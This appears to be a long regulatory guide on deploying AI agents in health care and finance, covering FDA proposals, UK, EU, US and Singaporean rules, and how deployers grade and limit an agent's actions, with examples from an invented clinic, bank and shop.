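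Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a commentary on the FDA Law Blog, that pass marks should follow from a specification of what the product must do, and that the FDA does not explain how to write one for a device whose outputs vary and may keep changing. Lenz wants this question answered before any discussion of risk and testing. That seems right, because a clinic can count how often its agent misses a warning sign but cannot judge whether the number is acceptable until someone has decided which signs the agent must catch and how reliably.

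One option the FDA raises for open-ended answers is to compare the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. An agent that misses slightly fewer warning signs than the median doctor would meet the median-clinician standard but could easily fall short of the panel's consensus.

#### Five ways to confirm performance in practice

Benchmarks may miss problems that appear only with real patients and real workflows. The FDA therefore describes five methods of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

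1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on real inputs from past patients, with synthetic cases added where data is thin.
2. Shadow deployment runs it in a live workflow but keeps its outputs out of the patient's care.
3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors who play patients.
4. Clinician adjudication has clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases.
5. A prospective study follows patients while the device is in use, sometimes as a randomised trial.

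The agency says that not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment and past transcripts are cheaper, but they can't show how a patient would respond to a conversational agent, because the patient never sees its replies. Actors can respond to those replies, so they would probably be worth the expense for the chest pain function, though they won't be frightened or in pain as a real patient may be.

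#### Less proof before launch, more monitoring after it

The paper's most contentious idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring once a device is on sale. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift, a gradual change in performance.

Innolitics has urged this trade on the agency since 2024 and stands to gain from it commercially, but its argument has merit. A premarket study tests one version on one population months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a company before the first sale. Monitoring continues as the model, patients and guidelines change.

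The weakness of accepting monitoring in place of evidence is that patients encounter errors before reviewers do. Suppose the clinic's agent holds 10,000 conversations a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 2,000, and clinicians review a random 2% (all invented figures). The agent would make about five such mistakes a month, and each month's sample would have roughly a 10% chance of including any of them. The clinic could easily go most of a year without seeing the problem. Targeted review would do better, but monitoring could make up for missing evidence only if the FDA specified closely how to do it.

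The FDA's past practice is another reason for doubt. Lenz points out that existing guidance already lets data gathered after launch fill some gaps, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. Device makers may not welcome having to monitor their products either. In comments to an earlier consultation, which Healthcare Dive reported, the trade group AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements and said there was no "one-size-fits all approach".

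#### A file on the underlying model

The FDA has suggested a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" for device makers that cannot inspect the language model they buy. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. A device maker could then refer to the file in its own application, with the developer's permission.

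The file would not count as approval of the model for any use. Device makers would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA concedes that model developers have limited incentive to disclose anything, and asks what would make the scheme useful. It also asks how device makers should detect changes that a developer makes to the model, and which changes should need FDA approval. One existing tool is the predetermined change control plan, in which a device maker describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA authorises the plan in advance.

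### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments by RAPS's *GenAI* count, and the advice varied widely. They came from patients, care providers and device firms, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes as a guide to risk and evidence but opposes using them to decide a device's legal class or its route to market. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place the same product differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design products with the category lines in mind rather than the risk.

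The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects to the word "competency", because it thinks the word implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate. In practice this may not differ much from the ten elements, most of which are already such tasks.

The Chamber's more consequential argument is that the FDA should not presume a function is riskier because a patient uses it, and should look at what stands between the output and a clinical decision. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a dose today. But nobody stands between the output of the clinic's chest pain function and the decision, so even by the Chamber's test it belongs near the top of the risk scale.

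Provider groups are more concerned with who is liable for mistakes. They want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because, they argue, the makers are best placed to evaluate them, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. An issue brief from the American Medical Association, which represents physicians, instead gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

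The division of labour is easier to defend, because only the organisation that set the agent up can see some faults, such as the shop's outdated returns page or an escalation inbox left unattended on Sundays.

Doubts about the FDA's authority come mainly from specialists in device law writing outside the docket. Lenz thinks the proposals for design and premarket review fit existing processes, but the monitoring proposals may need new powers. Arnold & Porter treats the need for legislation as an open question. If the FDA lacks the power to enforce monitoring, the trade becomes much less attractive, because the agency would give up evidence before launch in return for promises it could not enforce.

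The government does mean to take the work further. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the feedback would inform future guidance.

### Britain and the European Union

In British and EU law, whether a product is a medical device also depends first on its medical purpose, so the clinic's booking function would be outside device law. Neither has an exclusion for decision support like the American one, so software that advises doctors is more likely to be a device there.

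In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces regulations from 2002. Much medical software falls into the lowest risk class, where the maker declares its own conformity and registers the product. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required makers to monitor devices on the market and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The government has long planned to move more software into higher classes that require outside review. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme for testing difficult AI products under supervision, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in health care. Neither the programme nor the commission's advice imposes duties on deployers.

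In England, the National Health Service (NHS) standard DCB0160 requires an organisation that deploys a health IT system to manage its clinical risks. The organisation must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log and a written safety case. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to the manufacturer. Both standards apply whether or not the product is a medical device, so an NHS clinic may need a safety case for an agent that the MHRA would never review. NHS buyers also check data protection, security and accessibility through the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria.

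The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is stricter before a product reaches the market. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally at least class IIa, and class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The clinic's chest pain function would need a certificate and would probably fall into class IIb or III.

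A deployer in the EU can also unintentionally become the manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own name, changes the intended purpose, or modifies the product in a way that affects compliance. A clinic that bought an appointment agent and added triage questions would be at risk of this. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules, including those for software, but the proposal does not remove existing duties. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices will also apply from August 2028.

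### State rules on AI in care

American states regulate the care itself, whether or not the software counts as a medical device. Their laws are binding and already apply to many agents that the FDA does not oversee.

Disclosure is the most common requirement. In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a person. In a chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The clinic can omit the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, or if the message is about appointments or bills. Since January 2026, California has also barred AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed professional is providing the care, so naming an agent "Dr Maya" would risk breaking this rule. Texas requires providers who use AI in a patient's treatment to tell the patient, generally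 by the date of the service.

Some US states set tighter limits on AI in therapy. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but not to make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada forbids AI providers from claiming that their products can deliver mental health care. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to identify themselves as AI before first use, when a user returns after a week away, and whenever the user asks.

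A conversation about coping with anxiety might count as general wellness under federal law and as unlicensed therapy in Illinois. A company that deploys an agent nationally therefore has to find out where each patient is and adjust the agent to that state's rules, or apply the strictest rule everywhere.

States also decide who may prescribe, and they normally allow only licensed professionals to do so. The clinic's renewal function therefore needs a clinician's approval in most states, whatever the FDA concludes about the software. Utah relaxed its own rules for its prescription pilots, but no state can waive federal device law.

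### What a deployer can be required to show today

The invented clinic's binding obligations depend on where it operates and on who made the agent. If it bought the agent, a regulator, a court or an NHS buyer could reasonably expect to see the following:

- For every function that is a device, proof of the maker's FDA clearance or other authorisation, British registration or EU certificate, and evidence that the clinic uses the product only for the purpose it covers. If the clinic built the agent itself, it may owe all the manufacturer's duties.
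- For every function that it treats as outside device law, the reason. American law doesn't prescribe a form for this, but without a written analysis the clinic will struggle to answer an FDA inquiry.
- Reports of harm. American hospitals and many outpatient facilities must report deaths linked to a device within ten working days, to the FDA and to the maker. Doctors' offices are exempt from this rule.
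- The AI notice as patients saw it, the route to a person, and a record of each professional review that the clinic relied on to omit the notice.
- The licence of the clinician who approved each prescription or conducted the therapy.
- In the United States, a contract that binds any vendor handling patient information to federal privacy rules. In the NHS in England, the hazard log, the safety case and the name of the clinical safety officer.

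No regulator can yet require a score on the FDA's ten elements, a position on its grid or a master file for the model. But a patient's lawyer could cite the ten elements in court as evidence of what a careful developer would have tested. A clinic choosing between two vendors can already ask both for results on the ten elements and make those results a condition of the contract.

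## What financial regulators expect

Financial regulators license the firm, set duties on how it treats customers, and later check whether it met them. They usually do not require separate approval for an agent, so a bank can release one on its own judgment, as a shop can. Unlike a shop, the bank may later have to justify that judgment to a supervisor, which in Britain may hold a named executive responsible for it.

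Take an invented bank whose agent explains savings accounts and loans, moves money between a customer's own accounts, and opens disputes about card payments.

### Britain's three documents

Britain's financial regulators have said more about agents than most regulators, but have written no rules for them. The FCA repeated in June 2026 that it plans no AI-specific rules, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the other financial regulators agree. Firms mostly have to work out how existing requirements on consumer outcomes, accountability, outsourcing and resilience apply to each use of AI, according to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026).

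Three publications from the second half of 2026 help with that mapping. The Mills Review made seven recommendations to the FCA in July, and the regulator was working on six by October, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, on 19 October and last changed it on 1 December. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November and addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. The three publications create no new duties, but they interpret existing duties that are binding.

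The October examples come from supervision, talks with industry and schemes such as AI Live Testing. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. EconoTimes mentions examples on testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption. The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). The invented bank could test both its preparation for disruption and its reliance on the model provider by asking how a customer would block a stolen card if the provider's service failed on a Saturday night.

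The FCA expects a firm that uses agents to show that it understands how much autonomy they have, what risks follow, and which controls work in real time and under stress (Albu). It also wants agents to have clear limits, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

The Mills Review describes a spectrum of autonomy along which people move from doing each task to setting boundaries and watching results, so "a human is in the loop" would be a poor description of an agent's autonomy. In practice, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), a person can approve an action beforehand, supervise the workflow, or review only the exceptions. The bank might let its agent move £500 between a customer's own accounts unaided, since the customer can move it back, but require a member of staff to approve any refusal of a fraud claim.

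### The Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The detailed rules cover product design, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support.

The Duty requires more of the bank than consumer law requires of the kettle shop. Suppose a customer who has missed two loan repayments asks the agent about borrowing another £3,000. The agent quotes the right interest rate, explains the fees correctly and links to the application form. The conversation could still breach the Duty, because the bank knew she was in difficulty and its agent offered her more debt without mentioning help with her existing debt. A test set that only checks whether answers are true would miss this possible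 breach.

Language models are well known for inventing policies and misreading long conversations, so a bank would struggle to argue that an invented fee was not "foreseeable". But the Duty does not require a bank to prevent every customer loss. A bank that looked for likely failures, limited them and quickly put right any harm is in a far better position than one that relied on a disclaimer.

A firm's customer support must not make it harder to leave a product than to buy it. A firm would struggle to defend an agent that opens a savings account in one minute but sends customers who want to close one to a telephone queue.

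The Duty also requires firms to monitor outcomes and check whether some groups of customers do worse than others. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 conversations about card disputes in a month and gets 97.5% of them right. Of the 250 mistakes, 60 occur in the 500 conversations with customers who write in limited English. The error rate for this group is 12%, against 2% for everyone else, but the bank can't see that difference in the overall score. To find it, the bank needs a lawful way to group conversations, and it should decide on one before launch.

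Firms told the Mills Review that they did not know how to apply parts of the Duty to agents. A&O Shearman lists their questions, including how to provide evidence of outcomes when every conversation is different, and how to keep consent meaningful when a system acts continuously. A customer who agreed in January that an agent may "keep my savings working" has probably not given meaningful consent to a particular transfer in June. The bank would do better to record a narrower permission, with an amount, an end date and an easy way to withdraw it.

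### The senior manager's responsibility

British banks, insurers and many other financial firms must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager personally if it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This regime does not cover firms that offer only payment services or electronic money, but the Consumer Duty does.

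In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly, and that he had relied on the supplier's assurances about its readiness without questioning them enough. No prominent case has yet involved an agent, but a bank that buys its agent remains responsible for it. An executive who releases an agent because the model provider says it is safe would therefore be making much the same mistake.

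For the invented bank, reasonable steps probably start with the manager knowing what the agent can do on its own. She should also have approved its limits and receive figures that could reveal a failure, such as error rates by customer group and the number of chats closed. If those figures got worse, she should be able to show what she did about it. A&O Shearman reports that no firm asked Mills to change the accountability model, though many wanted clearer guidance on how to meet it. Mills sees personal accountability as a way of restraining firms that might otherwise treat fines as a cost of growth.

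### When an agent needs authorisation

The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need the FCA's authorisation from those that do not. Parliament defines it by activity, so whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does. The FCA has said that the label "technology provider" does not remove the need for authorisation, and that it will use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without it (Albu). Carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation or an exemption can be a crime, and customers may be able to undo the resulting agreements.

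The table lists a series of requests that one customer makes to a fictional money app. The classifications are only likely, because exemptions and details can change them.

| What the app does | Likely position in UK law |
|---|---|
| Explains what a stocks and shares ISA is | Information, with no authorisation needed |
| Says that people saving for decades often hold shares as well as cash | Generic advice, usually outside the perimeter |
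| Tells her to put £8,000 into a named fund | Advice on investments |
| Shows a persuasive message about an investment | Financial promotion, which an authorised firm must make or approve unless an exemption applies |
| Passes her details to a lender as part of its business | Credit broking |
| Gathers balances from her accounts at three banks | Account information, a regulated payment service |
| Sends a payment from her bank account when she asks | Payment initiation, also a regulated payment service |

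An agent can cross several of these regulatory lines in a five-minute conversation or over a year of product changes. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that an app that began by presenting financial information can come within the regulatory perimeter as its maker adds functions. The company should therefore repeat the analysis whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

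The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice probably fall inside it (EconoTimes). A general chatbot that remembers a user's salary, debts and plans can give an answer that looks very like a personal recommendation, and the FCA concedes that personalised context makes the question complex. Mills recommended a review of the regulatory perimeter within three to six months, which puts it between October 2026 and January 2027.

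Many consumers do not know which financial information and advice is regulated. In an FCA survey of 666 current and prospective investors aged 18 to 40, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. EconoTimes adds that in a larger survey, only 40% knew they would have no formal route to recourse after advice from a general-purpose tool. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA as warning that agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity".

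The invented bank's licence permits only certain activities. If these don't include advising on investments, its agent must not recommend a fund, however the customer phrases the question. Since April 2026, firms with a further permission have been able to offer "targeted support", meaning suggestions designed for a group of customers with similar circumstances. The bank should include these limits in the agent's intended use and test whether the agent keeps to them when customers press for advice, for instance by asking what it would do in their place.

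### Payments that a customer's agent instructs

Banks also have to decide how to treat agents that belong to their customers. The FCA asks firms to work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to, and where the customer can get help when something goes wrong. It also asks firms to consider whether it is appropriate to accept the agent's payment instructions at all, and what liabilities would follow (Albu). The FCA describes two ways consumers can delegate to an agent, either by approving each transaction or by letting it work within preset limits (Business Quarter).

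British payment law fits the first way better. A payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it, and a bank must normally refund an unauthorised one by the end of the next business day. The law also usually requires two independent identity checks for an electronic payment, such as a password and a phone. If an agent goes over its limit, the customer will say she never authorised the payment, but the bank may have received a valid instruction.

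The Mills Review calls for a standard mandate, set in advance, limited and revocable, which a bank could verify without asking the customer to identify herself at every step. It predicts that banks will demand their own confirmation from a human each time until someone settles who pays for an agent's mistakes (A&O Shearman). This is slow but sensible for any payment the bank could not recover. The FCA's chief data officer committed the regulator to working on a framework for identity, delegated authority and accountability, but gave no deadline (Rusu, 2026, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*).

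### The United States

FINRA is the private body that oversees American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, it warned that agents may act without a person checking, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, mishandle sensitive data, and take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. It suggested that firms monitor what an agent can access, decide where a person must step in, track the agent's actions and decisions, and restrict what it can do.

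These are suggestions, but FINRA's older rules are binding. A brokerage must have written procedures for supervising its business and must supervise what it tells customers, including through a chatbot. Federal rules require it to keep business communications for at least three years. If the invented bank's brokerage arm uses the agent, those rules clearly cover the transcripts. It is less clear that they cover the agent's internal tool calls, but without records of those calls, the firm would struggle to show how it supervised a trade that no employee placed.

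SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was long the main guidance on models for banks. Under it, regulators expected banks to have independent people challenge a model's design, monitor its performance, and compare its results with what actually happened. The federal bank regulators replaced it in April 2026 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and fast-changing. The new guidance therefore covers a conventional fraud-scoring model that the invented bank's agent consults, but not the agent that acts on the score.

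Regulators still expect banks to manage risk soundly and oversee their suppliers carefully, so a bank would be unwise to treat that gap as permission. The three practices that SR 11-7 called for suit agents well. SS1/23, the British equivalent for larger banks, defines models broadly enough to include those with qualitative outputs, so a language model fits its definition more easily.

The rules on disputed payments are much more precise. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts, generally gives a customer 60 days from the statement to report an error. The bank then has ten business days to investigate. If it provisionally credits her account within those ten days, it can take up to 45 days, or 90 for some transactions, including debit card purchases. If it rejects her claim, it must explain why in writing and give her the documents it relied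 on if she asks for them.

An agent can easily miss these deadlines because a customer can trigger them without using any special words. Suppose that on Monday 2 March 2026 a signed-in customer types that she doesn't recognise a $240 debit card payment. The agent suggests that she contact the merchant and closes the chat. She telephones on 18 March, and the bank opens a dispute that day. Her chat message had probably started the ten-business-day period, which would have ended on 16 March. The bank also could not require her to try the merchant first. In a 2023 report on chatbots, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that they may fail to recognise when a customer is invoking a legal right.

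A different rule, Regulation Z, covers credit cards. A customer disputing a bill normally has to write to the address the bank gives for disputes, and the bank must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. The agent therefore has to find out which kind of card the customer used before telling her what to do.

Under Regulation E, if a customer gives another person her card and PIN, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. It is unclear whether this rule also applies to payments made by the customer's own software agent, so a bank that relies on it to reject a claim can expect a dispute.

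### Singapore and the European Union

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has gone furthest in drafting AI risk guidelines for the whole financial sector. It published its proposal in November 2025, took comments until the end of January 2026, and proposed a 12-month transition once it issues the final version. The proposal covers generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Controls over data, testing, human oversight, suppliers, monitoring and changes would depend on the rating. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's view of the firm's risk. The final text may differ from the proposal, so it is worth checking before a bank relies on the proposal.

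The invented bank's dispute function would probably rate high on all three measures. It affects customers' money, it runs on a language model, and if staff see only the cases it escalates, the bank depends heavily on it.

In the EU, financial supervisors have so far fitted the AI Act to existing financial rules. The European Banking Authority reported in November 2025 that it had found no significant contradictions between the Act and banking and payments law, and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The securities supervisor, ESMA, told investment firms in 2024 that their boards remain responsible and that the duty to act in clients' best interests applies whatever tools the firms use. The insurance supervisor, EIOPA, issued an opinion in August 2025 on governing AI systems that the Act does not class as high-risk.

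Some of the firmest EU rules for a bank's agent come from consumer law. Since 19 June 2026, consumers who arrange a financial service at a distance through an online tool such as a chatbot have had the right to ask for a person. New consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, give a similar right when automated processing forms part of a credit check. A bank could therefore follow every governance principle the supervisors have published and still break the law if its agent has no one to hand the customer to. Separately, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms since January 2025 to manage their technology suppliers and report major IT incidents.

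### Existing duties or rules for AI

British regulators argue that duties about outcomes already cover agents. According to BCLP, a law firm, Rusu told MPs that the FCA did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules". In October the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, ruled out campaigning for new legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). A duty to avoid foreseeable harm still applies when the technology changes, and a bank cannot escape it by redesigning the product.

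In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for taking a wait-and-see approach, and said this exposed consumers to serious harm. However, it did not ask for an AI rulebook, only for practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing rules apply to AI.

Firms want clarity but disagree about its form. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, found that some members would welcome non-binding examples, while others wanted any clarification tied to well-evidenced problems. The second group's caution makes sense, because supervisors can come to treat examples as a standard for every firm. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warn the FCA will pursue failings it found at more than 200 companies. Lawyers have an interest in predicting trouble, but Latham & Watkins also expects closer scrutiny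 and advises firms to map their systems against the examples. Another lawyer, David Rundle, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples explain little about what the regulator expects.

Rundle has a point, because a firm that works from general duties may learn what they required only when a supervisor disagrees with it, and the manager who guessed wrong is personally at risk. But rules written for AI have trouble keeping up with the technology. The EU has already had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems, and the American bank regulators left generative models out of their new guidance.

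The Singaporean proposal seems the most useful of these texts for a bank's daily work because it lists the inventories, ratings and controls a supervisor would look for. A British or American bank could use the same list to organise its evidence under its existing duties. No regulator under either approach has said how many wrong answers an agent may give, or who pays when a customer's agent exceeds its mandate.

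### What an examiner could ask to see

A&O Shearman expects the FCA to focus its requests on evidence of outcomes under the Consumer Duty, senior managers' accountability and oversight of outside models. A British examiner could begin with the board's annual report on the Duty, the agent's results by customer group, and the statement of responsibilities that names the executive in charge. The bank should be able to show which permission covers each function or explain why the function needs none. An American examiner might ask instead for the brokerage arm's supervisory procedures, three years of customer messages, and proof that the bank met its deadlines on disputed payments.

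Policies and averages are easy to prepare, so a good examiner would also pick one closed case, such as the $240 debit card payment. The examiner could ask for the customer's first message and the time it arrived, the agent's reply, and the date the bank opened the dispute. The dates alone would show that the bank missed the deadline. The examiner would then ask which version of the agent was running, who approved it, and whether the tests before release included customers who describe an unauthorised payment without using the word "dispute".

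After that, the examiner would ask how many other customers received the same reply. The bank should be able to search its records for them, show what it repaid, and produce the report it sent to the responsible executive. Rusu has said that firms' reporting of major incidents should include significant AI failures and near misses (EconoTimes), so a British bank in this position should also record whether it told the regulator, and why. Tamara Raoufi of the law firm TLT advises building in accountability and auditability from the start, and this bank would need to have kept the March conversations to find the customers it owes.

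## Deciding what the agent may do

Regulators mostly leave the deployer to decide which jobs an agent takes on and how freely it does them. The deployer should settle both before testing starts, because testers need written limits to tell whether the agent has exceeded them. To set these limits, the deployer writes down the intended use, lists everything the agent can do or tell people, grades each item by how much harm a mistake would cause and whether anyone could undo it, and then chooses a limit for each.

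### Writing the intended use

"The agent helps patients with their medicines" is a poor intended use because it rules nothing out. Suppose the invented clinic wants its agent to renew statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs that many people take for decades. It could write:

> The agent renews statins for the clinic's adult patients who have taken the same dose for at least a year and had a blood test in the past 12 months. It works by chat, in English, for signed-in patients. It does not start, stop or change any medicine. It passes the conversation to a pharmacist if the patient is pregnant, has muscle pain or has started another medicine.

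A tester can write test cases for every clause of this, and a programmer can put some of the clauses into code. The patient's age, dose history and last blood test are in her record, so ordinary software can check them without the model. But her record won't show that her legs began to ache last week. The clinic depends on the agent to ask about such symptoms and understand the answer, so the clauses that cover them need the most testing.

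An easy way to find loose wording is to have two staff members separately sort 50 past requests into those the agent should handle and those it shouldn't. The agent will probably be inconsistent on the kinds of requests they disagree about.

### Listing actions and statements

One tool often allows several actions, so a list of the agent's tools doesn't show everything it can do. A bank's "update account" tool might change a marketing preference, a postal address or the phone number that receives security codes. A thief who changes the phone number may be able to take over the account, so that change needs its own entry in a list of actions. Writing notes and messages also counts as an action. If the agent writes "no side effects" in a patient's record, a doctor may rely on it months later.

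The deployer should list the agent's statements as well as its actions. Air Canada's chatbot took no action, but the airline still lost a tribunal case over what the chatbot told a customer. The list should include facts, promises, advice, reports of what the agent has done, and refusals. Refusals are easy to overlook because no money moves, but a customer who is wrongly told that she has missed a deadline may give up.

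A more capable agent needs a longer list because, as Ye and colleagues point out, each level of autonomy still has the unsolved problems of the levels below it. For example, an agent that prepares prescriptions for a doctor to sign can still explain the drug wrongly to the patient.

### Grading eight actions

The harm grade should reflect the worst plausible result for the customers who are likely to ask, since an average would understate the harm to, for example, a patient with kidney disease. Whether a mistake can be undone depends partly on whether someone will notice it in time. The FDA's grid uses an agent's independence as one of its two axes, but a deployer should leave independence out at this stage, because the deployer will use the grades to decide how much independence to allow.

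The table applies this to the invented shop, bank and clinic. The grades are judgments, and another deployer could reasonably reach different ones.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the clinic's opening hours | Low: a wasted trip | Yes, with a correction | One maintained source for the hours |
| Cancel a clinic appointment | Low to medium, depending on the wait for another | Only until another patient takes the slot | Patient confirms the date and doctor on screen |
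| Refund £40 for a faulty kettle | Low, and the shop bears it | Rarely, once the customer has the money | Cap on the amount; original card only |
| Tell a shopper she is too late to return it | Medium: she may lose money she is owed | Yes, if she challenges it | Code calculates the dates; every refusal offers a route to a person |
| Move £500 between a customer's own accounts | Usually low | Yes, by the customer | Cap on the amount |
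| Open a dispute about a card payment | Low if needless, high if the agent fails to open one | Yes, the bank can close it | Agent may open disputes but not close them |
| Pay £2,000 to someone the customer has never paid before | High | Often not | No tool for it |
| Renew a statin | Low for most patients, high for a few | Until the patient takes the tablets | Code checks the record; a clinician approves |

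The deployer should grade failures to act as well as wrong actions. In card disputes, for example, opening a needless dispute wastes some staff time, but failing to open a needed one can cost the customer her money and make the bank miss its deadlines. The agent should therefore be allowed to open disputes without restriction but not to close them.

The harm a delay would cause also matters. A patient who waits until tomorrow for her statin loses very little, so the clinic can have someone approve each renewal. A customer whose card has just been stolen needs it blocked immediately. Blocking a card is easy to reverse, so the bank should let the agent do it at once and have staff correct any mistakes afterwards.

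### What each limit costs

Six kinds of limit cover most cases, and a deployer can combine them.

- Leaving the tool out. An agent with no payment tool can't make a payment, whatever anyone writes to it. Staff then do that work, and some customers will give up before reaching them. The agent can also still promise a payment it has no means of making, so the deployer has to test for false promises.
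- Read-only access. The agent can look up an order but not change it. This prevents wrong changes, though not wrong answers or leaks of personal data, and a customer who wants something changed may have to explain it all again to a person.
- Caps on amounts. These limit the loss from each mistake, but customers with larger claims have to wait, including those whose claims are perfectly simple.
- The customer's confirmation. A customer will notice that the agent has picked the wrong appointment. She can't confirm that two drugs are safe together, and a dishonest customer will confirm anything. People also stop reading confirmations if they see too many.
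- A person's approval. At two minutes each, 3,000 prescription renewals a month take 100 hours of a clinician's time (invented figures). Cutting that to 20 seconds each saves money, but the clinician is then hardly checking. An approver also needs to see the patient's record, since the agent's summary may contain the very mistake she is supposed to catch.
- Fixed rules in ordinary code. A program can refuse every renewal without a recent blood test, and the model can't override it. Someone has to write such rules and keep them current, and they will be wrong for some unusual customers. They also depend on the information that reaches them.

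### The UpDoc clearance

The American company UpDoc makes a product that puts fixed rules behind a conversation about insulin. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025, less than three months after receiving the application. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced a clearance for what it called the first medical software with "patient-facing large language models". The FDA's documents describe a "Conversation Service" and do not mention a language model. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics cautioned in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that UpDoc might be referring to a newer device, but the law firm Steptoe treats the announced device and the one cleared in December as the same product.

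The product is intended only for adults with type 2 diabetes, by prescription, and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* excludes patients with type 1. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company describes its platform much more broadly, as a way for clinicians to deploy agents for various care tasks. A hospital that buys such a product should check each function it plans to use against the intended use that FDA cleared.

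Before the patient starts, a clinician uses a web portal to set her plan. The plan includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about worrying readings or symptoms. At home, the patient reports her readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin she has taken, by voice, chat or keypad. A compatible glucose meter can also send readings directly. The software then calculates her next dose from the clinician's plan using a deterministic method, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

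FDA records several further limits:

- One adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, unless the clinician sets a different limit.
- The dose can rise only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin and the clinician's plan. It can fall daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.
- The software does not interpret symptoms. A symptom that the plan covers may change the dose or lock the system. Any other symptom locks it, and the patient receives an instruction to seek medical attention.

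The FDA cleared the product without clinical testing. The company supplied software and cybersecurity tests, and studies in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks. It also showed that the product was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. Innolitics thinks the FDA probably accepted this route for a product with a conversational agent because its use is narrow and well controlled. The consultancy traces UpDoc to a randomised trial of a voice-based insulin assistant at Stanford. That trial ended in 2022, and the clearance does not rest on it.

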